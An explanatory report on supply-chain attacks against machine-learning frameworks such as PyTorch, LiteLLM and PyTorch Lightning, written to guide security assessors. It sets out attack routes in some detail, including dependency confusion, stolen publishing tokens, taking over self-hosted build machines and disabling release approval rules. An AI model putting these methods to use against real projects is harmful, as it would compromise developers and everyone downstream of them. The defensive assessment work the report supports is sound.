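# Supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks, and how far a security assessment can test for them

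## What a machine-learning framework is made of, and what an assessor has to judge

A machine-learning framework is a software library that developers use to build, train and run machine-learning models. The best known are TensorFlow, which was developed at Google, and PyTorch, which began at Meta AI and now belongs to the Linux Foundation (SecurityWeek). Both are open source, so anyone can read the code, use it for free and propose changes. A company that trains its own models typically writes the model design and training recipe, and takes most of the underlying code from a framework. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) reports that when Google moved its translation service to machine learning, the team's own code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500, which relied on TensorFlow's 2.5 million lines.

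A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software, equipment or services that someone else supplies. Frameworks are an obvious route. An attacker can tamper with PyTorch, or with a smaller package that PyTorch needs, and wait for an AI company to install the altered code. Security specialists call the project that produces the software "upstream" and everyone who installs it "downstream".

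### One installation

Suppose an engineer installs PyTorch on a new training machine with the usual one-line command. The command runs pip, Python's standard installer, which contacts a package index, a public server from which people install packages. Python's main index is PyPI, which has roughly 864,000 packages according to *github actions security in python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026). PyTorch also runs its own index, and PyTorch's *Notice* directs users there if they need builds for older graphics chips, so the same framework can reach a machine from at least two places.

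Users of a machine-learning framework mostly receive compiled packages rather than source code, the text that programmers write and other people can review. A build machine has already translated much of that text into instructions for a processor. PyTorch published version 2.15.0 on PyPI as 28 compiled packages, one for each combination of operating system, processor and Python version, with no source archive. The packages total 9.0 GB, and the one for an ordinary Linux server is 539 MB. Debian, a Linux distribution, counts about 1.3 million lines of Python and 0.9 million of C++ in the source of the older version 2.6.0. It is therefore hard to establish whether a given 539 MB file came from the public source, and PyTorch supplies no provenance attestation (a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a package) that would help. PyPI states in a standing notice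 to users that it distributes packages and does not audit them.

Next, pip fetches the dependencies, the other software PyTorch needs to run. PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026) lists 14 of them. Six come from NVIDIA and connect the framework to NVIDIA's graphics chips, one is a compiler called Triton, and the other seven are general-purpose Python libraries for tasks such as locking files, filling in text templates and doing algebra. PyTorch fixes five of the NVIDIA packages to an exact version. For most of the general-purpose libraries it sets only a minimum version, and for two it sets no limit. Unless the company has fixed the versions itself, pip will normally take the newest release that qualifies, so two machines set up a week apart can run different code under the same PyTorch version number. Many dependencies have dependencies of their own, and a flaw in one can affect all the software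 that relies on it. In 2019 researchers found a vulnerability in NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Lohn points out that every framework that relied on NumPy had it too.

All these files came from a build system (often called "CI/CD"), the automated machinery that tests source code, turns it into installable packages and publishes them. Nesbitt counts around 56,000 GitHub repositories where marking a version of the source for release automatically starts a rented machine that builds the package and uploads it to PyPI. But under PyTorch's policy as of version 2.6.0, someone has to carry out the last step by hand, and the publishing credential (the password, token or key that lets its holder upload a release) stays out of the project's online store of secrets.

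A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project or publish its releases. PyTorch names seven on its PyPI page, but more people probably have that authority. By its own account, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors permission to write to the repository, but allows only administrators and a bot to change the main body of code. The bot checks that a reviewer on a written list has approved each change it adds. An assessor who wants to know who can put code on an engineer's machine needs that list as well as the seven names, and the equivalent for each dependency.

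### What the installed code can reach

Code from a package runs with the rights of whoever runs it, and Python does not isolate outside code. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two tampered releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. The toolkit still worked normally, but according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code ran every time Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It searched the settings of up to 300 other running programs for passwords and keys, copied credential files for cloud services and for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and requested new access tokens from the cloud provider. Nobody has confirmed that any provider granted those requests.

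PyTorch arrives by the same route and would run with the same rights, but on a machine that also handles training data and a model's weights (the numbers that the model learns). A training program has to read the data, keep the weights in memory and save copies of them at intervals. The framework handles the weights throughout and often the data too, so tampered framework code could reach them without breaking into anything else.

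A framework such as PyTorch also does the arithmetic of training. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Malicious code in the framework could therefore degrade a model or steer its behaviour without stealing anything. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers of AI systems increasingly aim to disrupt them, for example by slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate, and that conventional security assessments often overlook these aims. An assessment that covers only theft would miss such attacks.

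The damage can also spread beyond one machine. Large models train on many machines, and the parts of PyTorch that pass work between them do not encrypt messages or check who sent them. The PyTorch project acknowledges that this design favours speed and assumes a trusted network, and that anybody with access to that network can run any code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. A malicious package on a single machine in the cluster could be enough to break the assumption that the network is trusted.

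### Why a framework is worth attacking

The plainest reason to attack a framework is its reach, since one attack can expose more companies than an attacker could break into one at a time. LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call language models from many companies, gets about 23 million downloads a week and has suffered two supply-chain attacks this year. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of data from the first attack, in March, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco.

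Frameworks also attract attackers because a small malicious addition is hard to spot in their large compiled files. The machines that run them hold model weights and cloud credentials, and have graphics chips that attackers can use for their own computing. The PyTorch project calls even its own test machines a lucrative target for misuse.

Frequent releases also help attackers. PyTorch (2026) scheduled version 2.12 for 13 May, and the project's calendars listed 2.13 for 8 July and 2.14 for 2 September. Version 2.15 came out on 28 October, which makes one release every eight weeks. For 2.14, the project also shortened the interval between freezing the code and releasing it to about three weeks. Version 2.14 included 2,995 changes from 487 contributors (PyTorch, 2026). A company that updates promptly accepts thousands of changes it has not read, but delaying leaves it running code with publicly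 known flaws.

Popularity also gives some protection, because many people are watching. Three security firms caught the agent-framework releases, and the bad LiteLLM release of October stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. But at its usual rate, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 240,000 times in that interval, although many of those downloads were probably of older versions. These attacks were also relatively easy to detect, because the code collected secrets and sent them to an outside server, which security firms look for. Code that only altered a calculation might go unnoticed for much longer.

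### Accident, plant or stolen release

Tampering is only one way an attacker can get in through a framework. An assessor has to distinguish three situations because the evidence for each is in a different place.

Sometimes the flaw is an accident that an attacker finds. PyTorch can load a saved model in a restricted mode, which is meant to stop a malicious file from running code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a mistake in that mode that let a specially made file corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run the attacker's code. PyTorch's policy had earlier called the mode secure "to our knowledge". Nothing suggests that anyone introduced the mistake deliberately. Flaws like this one get a public entry and usually a corrected version, so an assessor can check whether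 the client has installed it.

Sometimes a person with legitimate authority plants the flaw. Lohn recounts the case of event-stream, a small JavaScript library with two million downloads a week, whose sole maintainer, a tired volunteer, handed it over to another volunteer. The new maintainer promptly added code that stole Bitcoin from users of one wallet program. This was a backdoor, a function deliberately added and hidden to give an attacker access or change the software's behaviour under chosen conditions. Checking where the package came from would not have helped, since the project's legitimate maintainer had released it.

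In the remaining case, an outsider steals the access needed to publish a release. For the LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026, the attacker worked through the GitHub accounts of three of the company's engineers, apparently with stolen tokens. The attacker used one account to change the release process and start it, the second to approve the release and the third to delete the records, according to Help Net Security. The build records for one version of the product listed a source repository whose address differed from the genuine one by a single hyphen. A reviewer who read only the genuine source code could have found nothing wrong.

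Real cases are not always so easy to classify. PyTorch Lightning is a framework on top of PyTorch that simplifies training (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*). On 30 April 2026 its maintainers announced that releases 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code for stealing credentials. When they last updated their advisory, on 12 May, they were still investigating how the code had got in (reproduced in OSV, 2026, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*). They could still tell users to replace every key and token and to rebuild affected machines from a clean state, because users needed to do this however the code had got in.

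RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses a coarser division in its study of how attackers might steal model weights. In the first category, "discovering existing vulnerabilities in the ML stack", an attacker exploits flaws already in the software and hardware that machine learning runs on. In the second, "intentional ML supply chain compromise", an attacker with enough access or influence corrupts part of the stack, whether the chips, the data labels, the software or the model itself. RAND's examples include a malicious package that replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies in 2022. The PyTorch loading flaw belongs in the first category, and the kinds of attack seen in event-stream and LiteLLM belong in the second.

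The line between intentional compromise and existing flaws is useful but a little blurred. RAND classifies a set of vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across machines, as intentional compromise, although by its own definitions they look more like existing flaws that attackers exploited. A careful saboteur would blur the line further by planting a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, since code contains no record of intent. RAND also covers only the theft of weights, so an assessor who uses its two categories has to add sabotage of the model to both.

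### Three kinds of assessment and one awkward fact

A company can buy several kinds of service to find out how exposed it is to attack, and people use their names loosely. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into an agreed set of systems within an agreed time, and report the vulnerabilities they managed to exploit. A red team is also authorised to attack the organisation, but it usually has a goal, such as reaching the model weights, and behaves as a real attacker would, so it tests whether the defenders notice the attack as well as whether the defences stop it. AI companies also use "red-teaming" for a different activity, trying to get harmful answers out of a model. In an audit, the auditor compares configurations, records and procedures with a written standard, without attacking anything.

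A penetration tester on the engineer's machine might discover that the unprotected traffic between training machines is exposed to the office network. A red team might use a stolen laptop to reach the model's weights. An auditor might establish that the company never pins the versions of its dependencies. These findings are all worth knowing, and they all concern things the client controls.

The weak point may lie in a project that the client does not own. RAND observes that supply-chain attacks strike third-party suppliers, so even an organisation with perfectly secure coding practices may be vulnerable. The client cannot tell PyTorch's reviewers how to review code, inspect NVIDIA's build machines, or authorise a red team to attack either project. Expertise is also scarce. Lohn wrote in 2021 that few red-team members knew AI and even fewer knew its supply chain. The assessor has to judge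 from outside how well other people's projects guard their code, and from inside the client's systems how far a bad release would get before anyone there noticed.

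## Tracing where installed packages come from

Assessors can't judge a company's exposure to a package without knowing whether the company runs it, so they start with an inventory. It lists every package an installation brings in, which other package required it, and the address each file came from. Many security teams call this a software bill of materials, or SBOM. Four attacks on machine-learning packages, one in 2022 and three in 2026, are a fair test of how much warning an SBOM gives.

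### Making the inventory

PyTorch's 14 direct dependencies have dependencies of their own. Jinja2, the template library, requires MarkupSafe, and SymPy, the algebra library, requires mpmath. An engineer who installs PyTorch may never have heard of MarkupSafe or mpmath. A working training environment also contains tools for loading data, tracking experiments and calling other models, each with its own layers of dependencies.

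Most engineers asked for a list of installed packages will run `pip freeze`, but the names and versions it prints are not enough to trace where the packages came from. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), on two attacks that March, warns that the output lacks checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if someone alters the file. The output also lacks the index that each package came from. Pip does not store the index with an installed package, so the assessor usually cannot recover it from the machine afterwards.

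Pip can provide much better information before installation than after it. In a dry run, pip works out everything it would install, without installing it, and writes a report with the version, checksum and full download address of each package. The report also marks which packages the user requested and which were included because another package needed them. Some teams already keep a lock file, which fixes the exact packages that every machine should get, and a good lock file contains much the same information.

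| Source of the list | Names and versions | Which package needs which | Where each file comes from | Checksums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pip freeze` | Yes | No | Only for packages installed from a direct address | No |
| `pipdeptree`, a separate tool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `pip install` with `--dry-run`, `--ignore-installed` and `--report` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock file from uv, a newer installer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

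The dry run should take place on a machine configured like the client's, because pip also reads settings from configuration files and environment variables, which may include an extra index that everyone has forgotten. The machine should also be disposable, with pip restricted to prebuilt packages, since pip sometimes has to run code from a source archive to find out what the package depends on.

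The assessor can use the report to group the packages by the server they come from. In most companies, the majority will come from PyPI. For every other server, the assessor needs to ask who runs it, who can upload to it, and whether anything on it has the same name as a project on PyPI. If every address points to a mirror inside the company, the assessor has to find out where the mirror gets its copies, because otherwise the inventory won't show where the packages came from before they reached the company.

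Even a careful list of installed packages misses some software and machines. NumPy's compiled packages contain a copy of OpenBLAS, a linear algebra library, which pip does not list because it is not a separate Python package. Laptops are also easy to forget, as are rented machines that exist for only a few minutes to run a build. After the attack on LiteLLM in March, its maintainers shared scripts from users that search past build logs for the bad versions, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These scripts can only check builds whose logs the company has kept.

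### One name on two indexes

PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds of its unfinished code for people who want it before the next release. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which contained the Triton compiler and was served from PyTorch's own nightly index. Someone else then uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, with malicious code added, and people who installed the nightly build with pip from 25 to 30 December got that package instead.

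In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package on a public index under the name of a package the victim expects to get from somewhere else, and the victim's installer downloads the attacker's copy instead. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into the real project.

Pip's documentation states that no location has priority when pip searches for a package. Pip checks all of them and takes the best match, which is ordinarily the highest version number that meets the requirement. PyTorch explained that pip picked the wrong copy because the PyPI index "takes precedence", which describes what happened to its users but is not pip's rule. PyTorch's account doesn't give the impostor's version number, but under this rule pip must have ranked it at least as high as the genuine package.

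A company can't protect itself by making its private index the main one and PyPI the extra, though it could if PyPI really took precedence. Under its actual rule, pip still compares the versions on both, and an attacker can choose a very high version number. Whoever controls an extra index can also offer a "newer" version of any package, including NumPy, so a company that adds an index for one package is trusting that index's operator with every package.

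The assessor can check whether the installer's settings replace PyPI with another index or add one alongside it. Adding an index allows this confusion, while replacing PyPI does so only if the new index itself draws on PyPI. The assessor also needs to know which installer each team uses, because two teams with the same list of requirements can end up with packages from different places. By default, uv takes a package only from the first index that lists its name, so the order of indexes does matter there.

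The fake torchtriton package collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, which look up the numerical address for a web name and which many companies let through their firewalls. It could upload only files smaller than about 100 kilobytes. The weights of a large model are far bigger than that, but an SSH key is small enough to upload and may give access to the server that holds the weights.

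According to PyTorch, the malicious program ran only when code loaded Triton, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not load Triton by default, so many of the people who downloaded the package probably never ran the program. The package was downloaded roughly 2,300 times. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

The uploader later claimed to have meant no harm. Researchers do sometimes publish harmless packages to find out which companies are vulnerable, but they only need to collect a machine's name to do that, and this program took private keys. In any case, the claim is of little use to an assessor, because a company whose keys were taken has to replace them whatever the recipient intended.

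PyTorch learned of the malicious package at around 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December, though its account does not identify who reported it. The project renamed its dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. It also withdrew the nightly builds that needed torchtriton, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the old name to the project. This was a sensible repair, but it protects only one name. Pip's rule did not change, so a company with 40 internal packages would need to protect each name separately.

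An inventory would have helped most in this case. An assessor who had listed the nightly build's packages in early December 2022 would have seen that torchtriton came from PyTorch's own server. A search on PyPI would have shown whether PyTorch also controlled the name there. Running this search for every package that does not come from PyPI takes a few minutes and reveals the weakness before anyone exploits it.

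The method is still in use. OSV's *MAL-2026-1137* (2026) describes a package from March called fwk-amigapython, probably an attempt at dependency confusion, whose code activated only in particular environments, where it sent out cloud tokens and waited for commands. A month later someone uploaded a package whose name suggested Microsoft's Azure AI services. It only reported back that somebody had installed it, and OSV's *MAL-2026-2831* (2026) classes it as a probable security test. An assessor who finds such a package on a client's machine should ask whether the client has hired testers before assuming it is an attack.

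### LiteLLM and the scanner that exposed its credential

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project under a misleading name, as torchtriton did. Attackers also inject malware into projects already in wide use, as they did with LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. PyPI treats this as a different problem. Checking names does not help against it, because the package has the correct name.

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system to check for known vulnerabilities. Akamai (2026), a cloud and security company, traces it to a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's GitHub repository, which a group called TeamPCP exploited to steal an access token. Reports that the group had used the token emerged on 19 March, about three weeks after the theft. The compromise of Trivy then exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM. PyPI describes this credential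 as an API token, a long-lived key that works until somebody cancels it. LiteLLM's own notice was more cautious, saying that it believed Trivy was the origin and suspected that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

Whichever it was, the attacker could now upload to PyPI directly. The LiteLLM source code on GitHub stayed clean and, unlike in the October attack, the project's build system was not involved in making the bad packages. Datadog Security Labs places the March attack in a longer campaign that had already reached npm (the main index for JavaScript packages) and the security company Checkmarx. On 27 March it reached Telnyx, a Python library for telephone services. According to PyPI, such a campaign keeps going because the malware steals keys from developers' machines, and some of those keys allow uploads to further packages.

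Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 UTC, with the malicious code in the part that runs LiteLLM as a gateway server. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and was worse because it added a small file that launched the malware whenever Python started, as the agent-framework code did in November.

The code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also reports that if the code found suitable credentials on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it read all the secrets stored in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. One careless installation could therefore have exposed the entire cluster a company uses to train its models.

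FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found the LiteLLM malware because of a bug in the malicious code. The code started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again and started another copy, until the machine crashed. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed the malicious release as a dependency, without anyone at the company choosing it. The engineer who investigated used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) reports in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude confirmed the malicious file in a fresh download inside an isolated container and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI. PyPI received twelve more reports from users. Without the bug, the first report might have come much later.

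By 13:03 UTC, the owner's account had closed the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding it with spam. FutureSearch concluded from this that the attacker very likely controlled the author's accounts. A client that relies on a project's own page for warnings should have a second source.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and its two founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), repeated the figure in a later update, *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the quarantine, which stops further downloads. On PyPI's timeline, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. PyPI's figure deserves more trust because PyPI operates the index and carried out the quarantine.

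The download counts differ for the same reason. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. Neither is a count of victims, since an automatic build may download the same package many times a day. A client that searched only 40 minutes of old logs would have cleared machines that had installed the malware. The range to use is LiteLLM's own recommendation, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by the end of which PyPI had deleted the packages.

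An inventory of installed packages could not have revealed the attack in advance. The packages came from the right project on the right index, and a customer's inventory would not have included Trivy, which ran only on LiteLLM's build machines. Such an inventory covers what the client installs but not the tools its suppliers use to make it.

It would, however, have revealed who was exposed. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the bad releases to be installed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took the latest version. In February, an assessor could have seen that a client had LiteLLM on its machines, which package had brought it in, and that nothing fixed its version. LiteLLM's official container image, which does fix versions, was not affected. On the day of the attack, a client with a current list of its installed packages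 could have found the affected machines in minutes, while one without a list would have had to ask every team.

### PyTorch Lightning

The malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, followed five weeks later, on 30 April. The case resembles the LiteLLM one, and Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes it to a compromised publisher account. The maintainers' advisory does not confirm this. They replaced every credential in their release process, which fits Sonatype's explanation but would have been sensible in any case. A stolen credential is the most likely cause, but an assessor should record it as likely rather than established.

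The code ran when a program loaded Lightning, so unlike the code in the second LiteLLM release, it needed someone to use the package. That requirement offers little protection on a training machine, where people install Lightning in order to use it. According to Microsoft's analysis, as quoted by Paganini, the code quietly downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to run 11.4 megabytes of scrambled code. A Python package for training models has no obvious reason to download a JavaScript engine, so a company that monitors what its training machines download could have noticed.

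Sonatype says the malware also published infected versions of packages. If a researcher at an AI company that releases its own open-source tools installed Lightning, they might have passed the infection on to the company's users.

Several parties detected the releases quickly. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists three security firms that confirmed the malware the same day: Socket, Aikido and StepSecurity. Microsoft says that its Defender antivirus software detected the malware and that the company alerted the maintainers. It is unclear who detected it first. PyPI then quarantined the whole project, so for a while nobody could install even the clean version 2.6.1 from there. During the incident, a client without its own copy would have had to stop building new training machines or get the package from a less familiar source.

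An inventory made in advance would have shown Lightning as an ordinary package from its usual source. The client could still have used it to find which machines to check, provided that somebody searched for the right name. Lightning is on PyPI under two names, `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`. The Python advisory database entry uses `pytorch-lightning`, while the analysis that Paganini quotes and NewMaxx's account use `lightning`. A search for only one name could have missed some of the affected machines.

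A vulnerability database may also list a malicious release late. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) was published on 29 June, two months after the attack. Many companies automatically check their inventories against such databases, and a check in May that used only this database would not have flagged the malicious releases.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

The attack on agent-framework in November was smaller. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), published by the security firm Wiz, dates the first malicious release to 20:35 UTC on 17 November and the second to about 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30. Three security firms, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught them. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was able to upload the second release even after PyPI had quarantined the first. The damage was limited partly because the attacker sent the stolen data to a free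 public service that captured at most 50 deliveries, though each could contain working cloud credentials.

Read had not confirmed a cause on the day of the attack. Attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise durabletask, another of Microsoft's Python packages, earlier in the year, but Wiz did not link the two attacks. Microsoft has said that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*. Microsoft still took the repository offline and reopened it on 30 November. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, called the closure a necessary precaution. During the closure, anyone who wanted to compare a package with its source needed an earlier copy of the repository.

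Before the attack, an assessor would have seen from the inventory whether the client had pinned the package to an exact version. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a loose requirement, such as any version from 1.26 upwards, was enough to let the malware in.

The releases also departed from Microsoft's usual practice, which is to publish a compiled package and a source archive together, along with a matching version of a companion package, agent-framework-core. The first bad release, 1.26.1, had no source archive, still depended on version 1.26.0 of the companion, and matched no release in Microsoft's repository. FutureSearch had noticed the same mismatch with the repository in LiteLLM 1.82.8. A client can check for such differences automatically before it accepts a new version, but the check has to account for each project's usual practice.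 PyTorch published version 2.15.0 without a source archive, for example, so a missing archive is not a warning sign for PyTorch.

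## Examining the build and release system

When a package contains malicious code that is not in its public source, as in the agent-framework attack, an attacker has added the code after the source stage. The attacker may have stolen a publishing credential and uploaded the package directly. Or they may have taken control of the build system, so that the project's own machines built the malicious package and published it through the usual channel. The second method is harder to notice because the result can look like an ordinary release.

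### From a proposed change to a package

Most machine-learning frameworks keep their code on GitHub, and many use its build service, GitHub Actions, which is free for public projects. Someone who wants to change PyTorch copies the code, edits the copy and submits a proposal. GitHub Actions then reads instruction files stored with the code and starts the jobs they describe. One job might check the formatting, while others compile the code and test it on different hardware. If reviewers accept the change, more jobs run on the updated code. At release time, further jobs compile the packages and, in many projects, also sign and upload them. In 2023 PyTorch had more than 70 of these files and typically started more than ten runs an hour.

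Each job runs on a machine supplied by either GitHub or the project. GitHub's "hosted" machines start clean and disappear when their job ends. A project can also attach its own machines, for example to test unusual or expensive hardware. Unless the project configures them differently, these machines persist, so a program that one job leaves behind can still be running when the next job starts. Some fairly large organisations attached such machines to public repositories even though GitHub's documentation, quoted in Khan's *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, recommends against it because any stranger's proposal might run dangerous code on them.

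An attacker who controls the build system can add code after review, so the public source stays clean while everyone who installs the release gets the altered package. Build systems also hold credentials that few individual developers have, such as the keys for uploading releases and the tokens of the bots that merge code. Taking over one developer's laptop gives an attacker less power. The attacker can propose changes in that person's name, and perhaps approve other people's, but at PyTorch a change would still need a listed reviewer's approval and would remain visible in the public history.

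The exception is a laptop belonging to someone with full control of the project's GitHub organisation, since an attacker can use that person's token to change the build system as well. LiteLLM lost such a token in October.

### A typo fix at PyTorch

In the summer of 2023, two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, showed that an outsider could take over much of PyTorch's build system. They began with PyTorch's public job records, which listed several persistent machines. The records also showed that jobs for some outside contributors started without approval, because GitHub's default setting required approval only for first-time contributors.

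The researchers corrected a typo in a documentation file, and PyTorch accepted the change. This made them contributors, so code in their later proposals would run without manual approval (Willison, 2024). They submitted a draft proposal with code that gave them remote control of three PyTorch build machines, and they confirmed that they had administrator rights on one. Their connection used the same GitHub software that the machines ran for normal work, so a firewall was unlikely to block it.

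From there they obtained three kinds of credential. One was the temporary token that GitHub gives each job. Some of PyTorch's jobs had tokens that could write to the repository. The pair took one of these from a job in progress, deleted the records of their activity, and added Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release to prove they had access. The same token would have let them attach a malicious file to the release.

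The researchers' temporary token expired when its job ended, but it let them start another job that used longer-lived tokens belonging to two of PyTorch's bots. Those tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, many of them private. The researchers also got keys to PyTorch's Amazon cloud account, where they could write to the storage area that held finished releases.

The bots' tokens were probably the most valuable. The researchers could have used one bot to submit a change and the second to approve it, then had a third bot merge it into the main code. Requiring a second party's approval for every change offers little protection if one intruder controls both parties. The researchers did not try this attack, although past changes in the repository indicated that it would work. They also did not establish which download sites took files from the Amazon storage or demonstrate an upload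 to PyPI. They had found several ways to publish altered PyTorch code, but it is unclear how many users each would have reached.

The researchers reported the problem to Meta's reward programme on 9 August 2023. In October Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10% for the delay. Earlier that year another researcher, Marcus Young, had received $10,000 for running code on a single PyTorch build machine, so the project had already been warned once.

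### TensorFlow, and what the projects changed

Praetorian, the security company where Khan and Stawinski worked, published a similar finding about TensorFlow in January 2024. TensorFlow had also attached persistent machines to its public repository and let previous contributors' code run on them without approval. Its job tokens had write access to the repository, so an intruder could have altered the releases on GitHub. Praetorian also described a way to reach the credential that TensorFlow used to publish on PyPI. With that credential, an intruder could have put malicious code into the package that users normally install, which goes further than what the researchers had shown for PyTorch.

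By 20 December 2023, TensorFlow required approval for jobs from all outside contributors, including those who had contributed before, and had made the tokens for jobs on its own machines read-only. PyTorch did not adopt the approval rule at first, though the researchers called it the easiest fix. It added other controls instead, which the researchers had not examined closely enough to judge.

Under PyTorch's security policy, as of version 2.6.0, jobs from people outside the project need approval. Regular contributors with write permission are exempt, which keeps the number of approvals manageable. According to the policy, some test machines still persist between unrelated jobs, and an intruder could remain hidden on one. Release builds and jobs that merge code must therefore run on machines that exist for only one job. PyTorch also stopped relying on GitHub's store of secrets. It does not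 publish packages on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write permission could overwrite them.

TensorFlow mainly made it harder for an attacker to get in, while PyTorch put more effort into limiting what an intruder would gain. An assessor should look for both. Requiring a maintainer's approval helps only if the maintainer reads the code first, and a maintainer may not realise what approval allows. Willison suggested that GitHub make this more obvious. Limits on what an intruder can reach still work after a careless approval, but they depend on the project keeping its release machines separate from its test machines, year after year, across dozens of instruction files.

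Moving every job to GitHub's hosted machines would solve the persistence problem, and the researchers recommend it for code from outsiders. But in July 2023 Khan found the same weakness in the repository where GitHub prepares the software for all its hosted machines. A one-character correction was enough to become a contributor there. Khan then kept access to an internal GitHub machine for five days, until GitHub began to act on the report. During that time Khan could have changed code that went into weekly updates. It is not publicly known whether a later check would have caught an altered update. GitHub paid $20,000 for the finding, four times Meta's basic award for PyTorch.

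### LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline

Researchers reached PyTorch and TensorFlow before any known attacker did. Attackers did reach LiteLLM, although it had recently taken steps to protect its releases. After attackers uploaded packages directly to PyPI in March, the company rebuilt its release process. It announced on 30 March that version 1.83.0 came from a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company also moved the release process to a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish.

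LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which lets a named build process upload packages without the project having to store a long-lived key. This was an improvement because it removed the kind of credential that attackers had apparently used in March, but it also made the build process a more valuable target.

According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), someone published a configuration file on 27 May that contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

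The agents on this platform submitted code changes to GitHub, so the platform needed a GitHub token. The safe choice would have been a token from a separate account with narrow permissions. LiteLLM had instead supplied an unrestricted token from the account of one of the organisation's owners, which gave the attacker full control of all the company's repositories. This type of token comes from GitHub's command-line program. Its user has already passed the two-factor login, and GitHub does not ask for the second factor again before sensitive changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reported that attackers concentrated on tokens of this type after the compromise of a build tool called Nx in August 2025, because they give prolonged access.

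The attacker next added code to internal repositories so that build jobs would expose the secrets they could access, much as Khan and Stawinski had done at PyTorch. The attacker obtained tokens belonging to two more engineers with maintainer rights, and tokens for several other internal systems.

With three people's accounts, the attacker could imitate a normal release. The attacker first had to point the release process at the lookalike repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules and pushed the change through. Two stolen accounts were then enough to start and approve the release. Approval normally had to come from the account on the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement earlier the same week so that any two engineers could send out urgent fixes.

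Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule even if it had not been relaxed. Wang believes the attacker used separate accounts to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs. If so, keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to take one more visible step, which might have helped only if someone was watching. The uncancelled key and the owner's token mattered more than the relaxed rule, and neither was part of the new pipeline. An assessor who examined only the pipeline in September would have found good controls, but could have missed an experimental tool that could override them.

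LiteLLM's outside audit had a similar gap. After March, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit its gateway server, the product that customers run. The audit was worth doing, but a product audit does not normally cover which tokens staff have given to an internal tool. When a supplier mentions an audit, the assessor should ask what the auditors were allowed to look at.

### Detection, and a change in the official story

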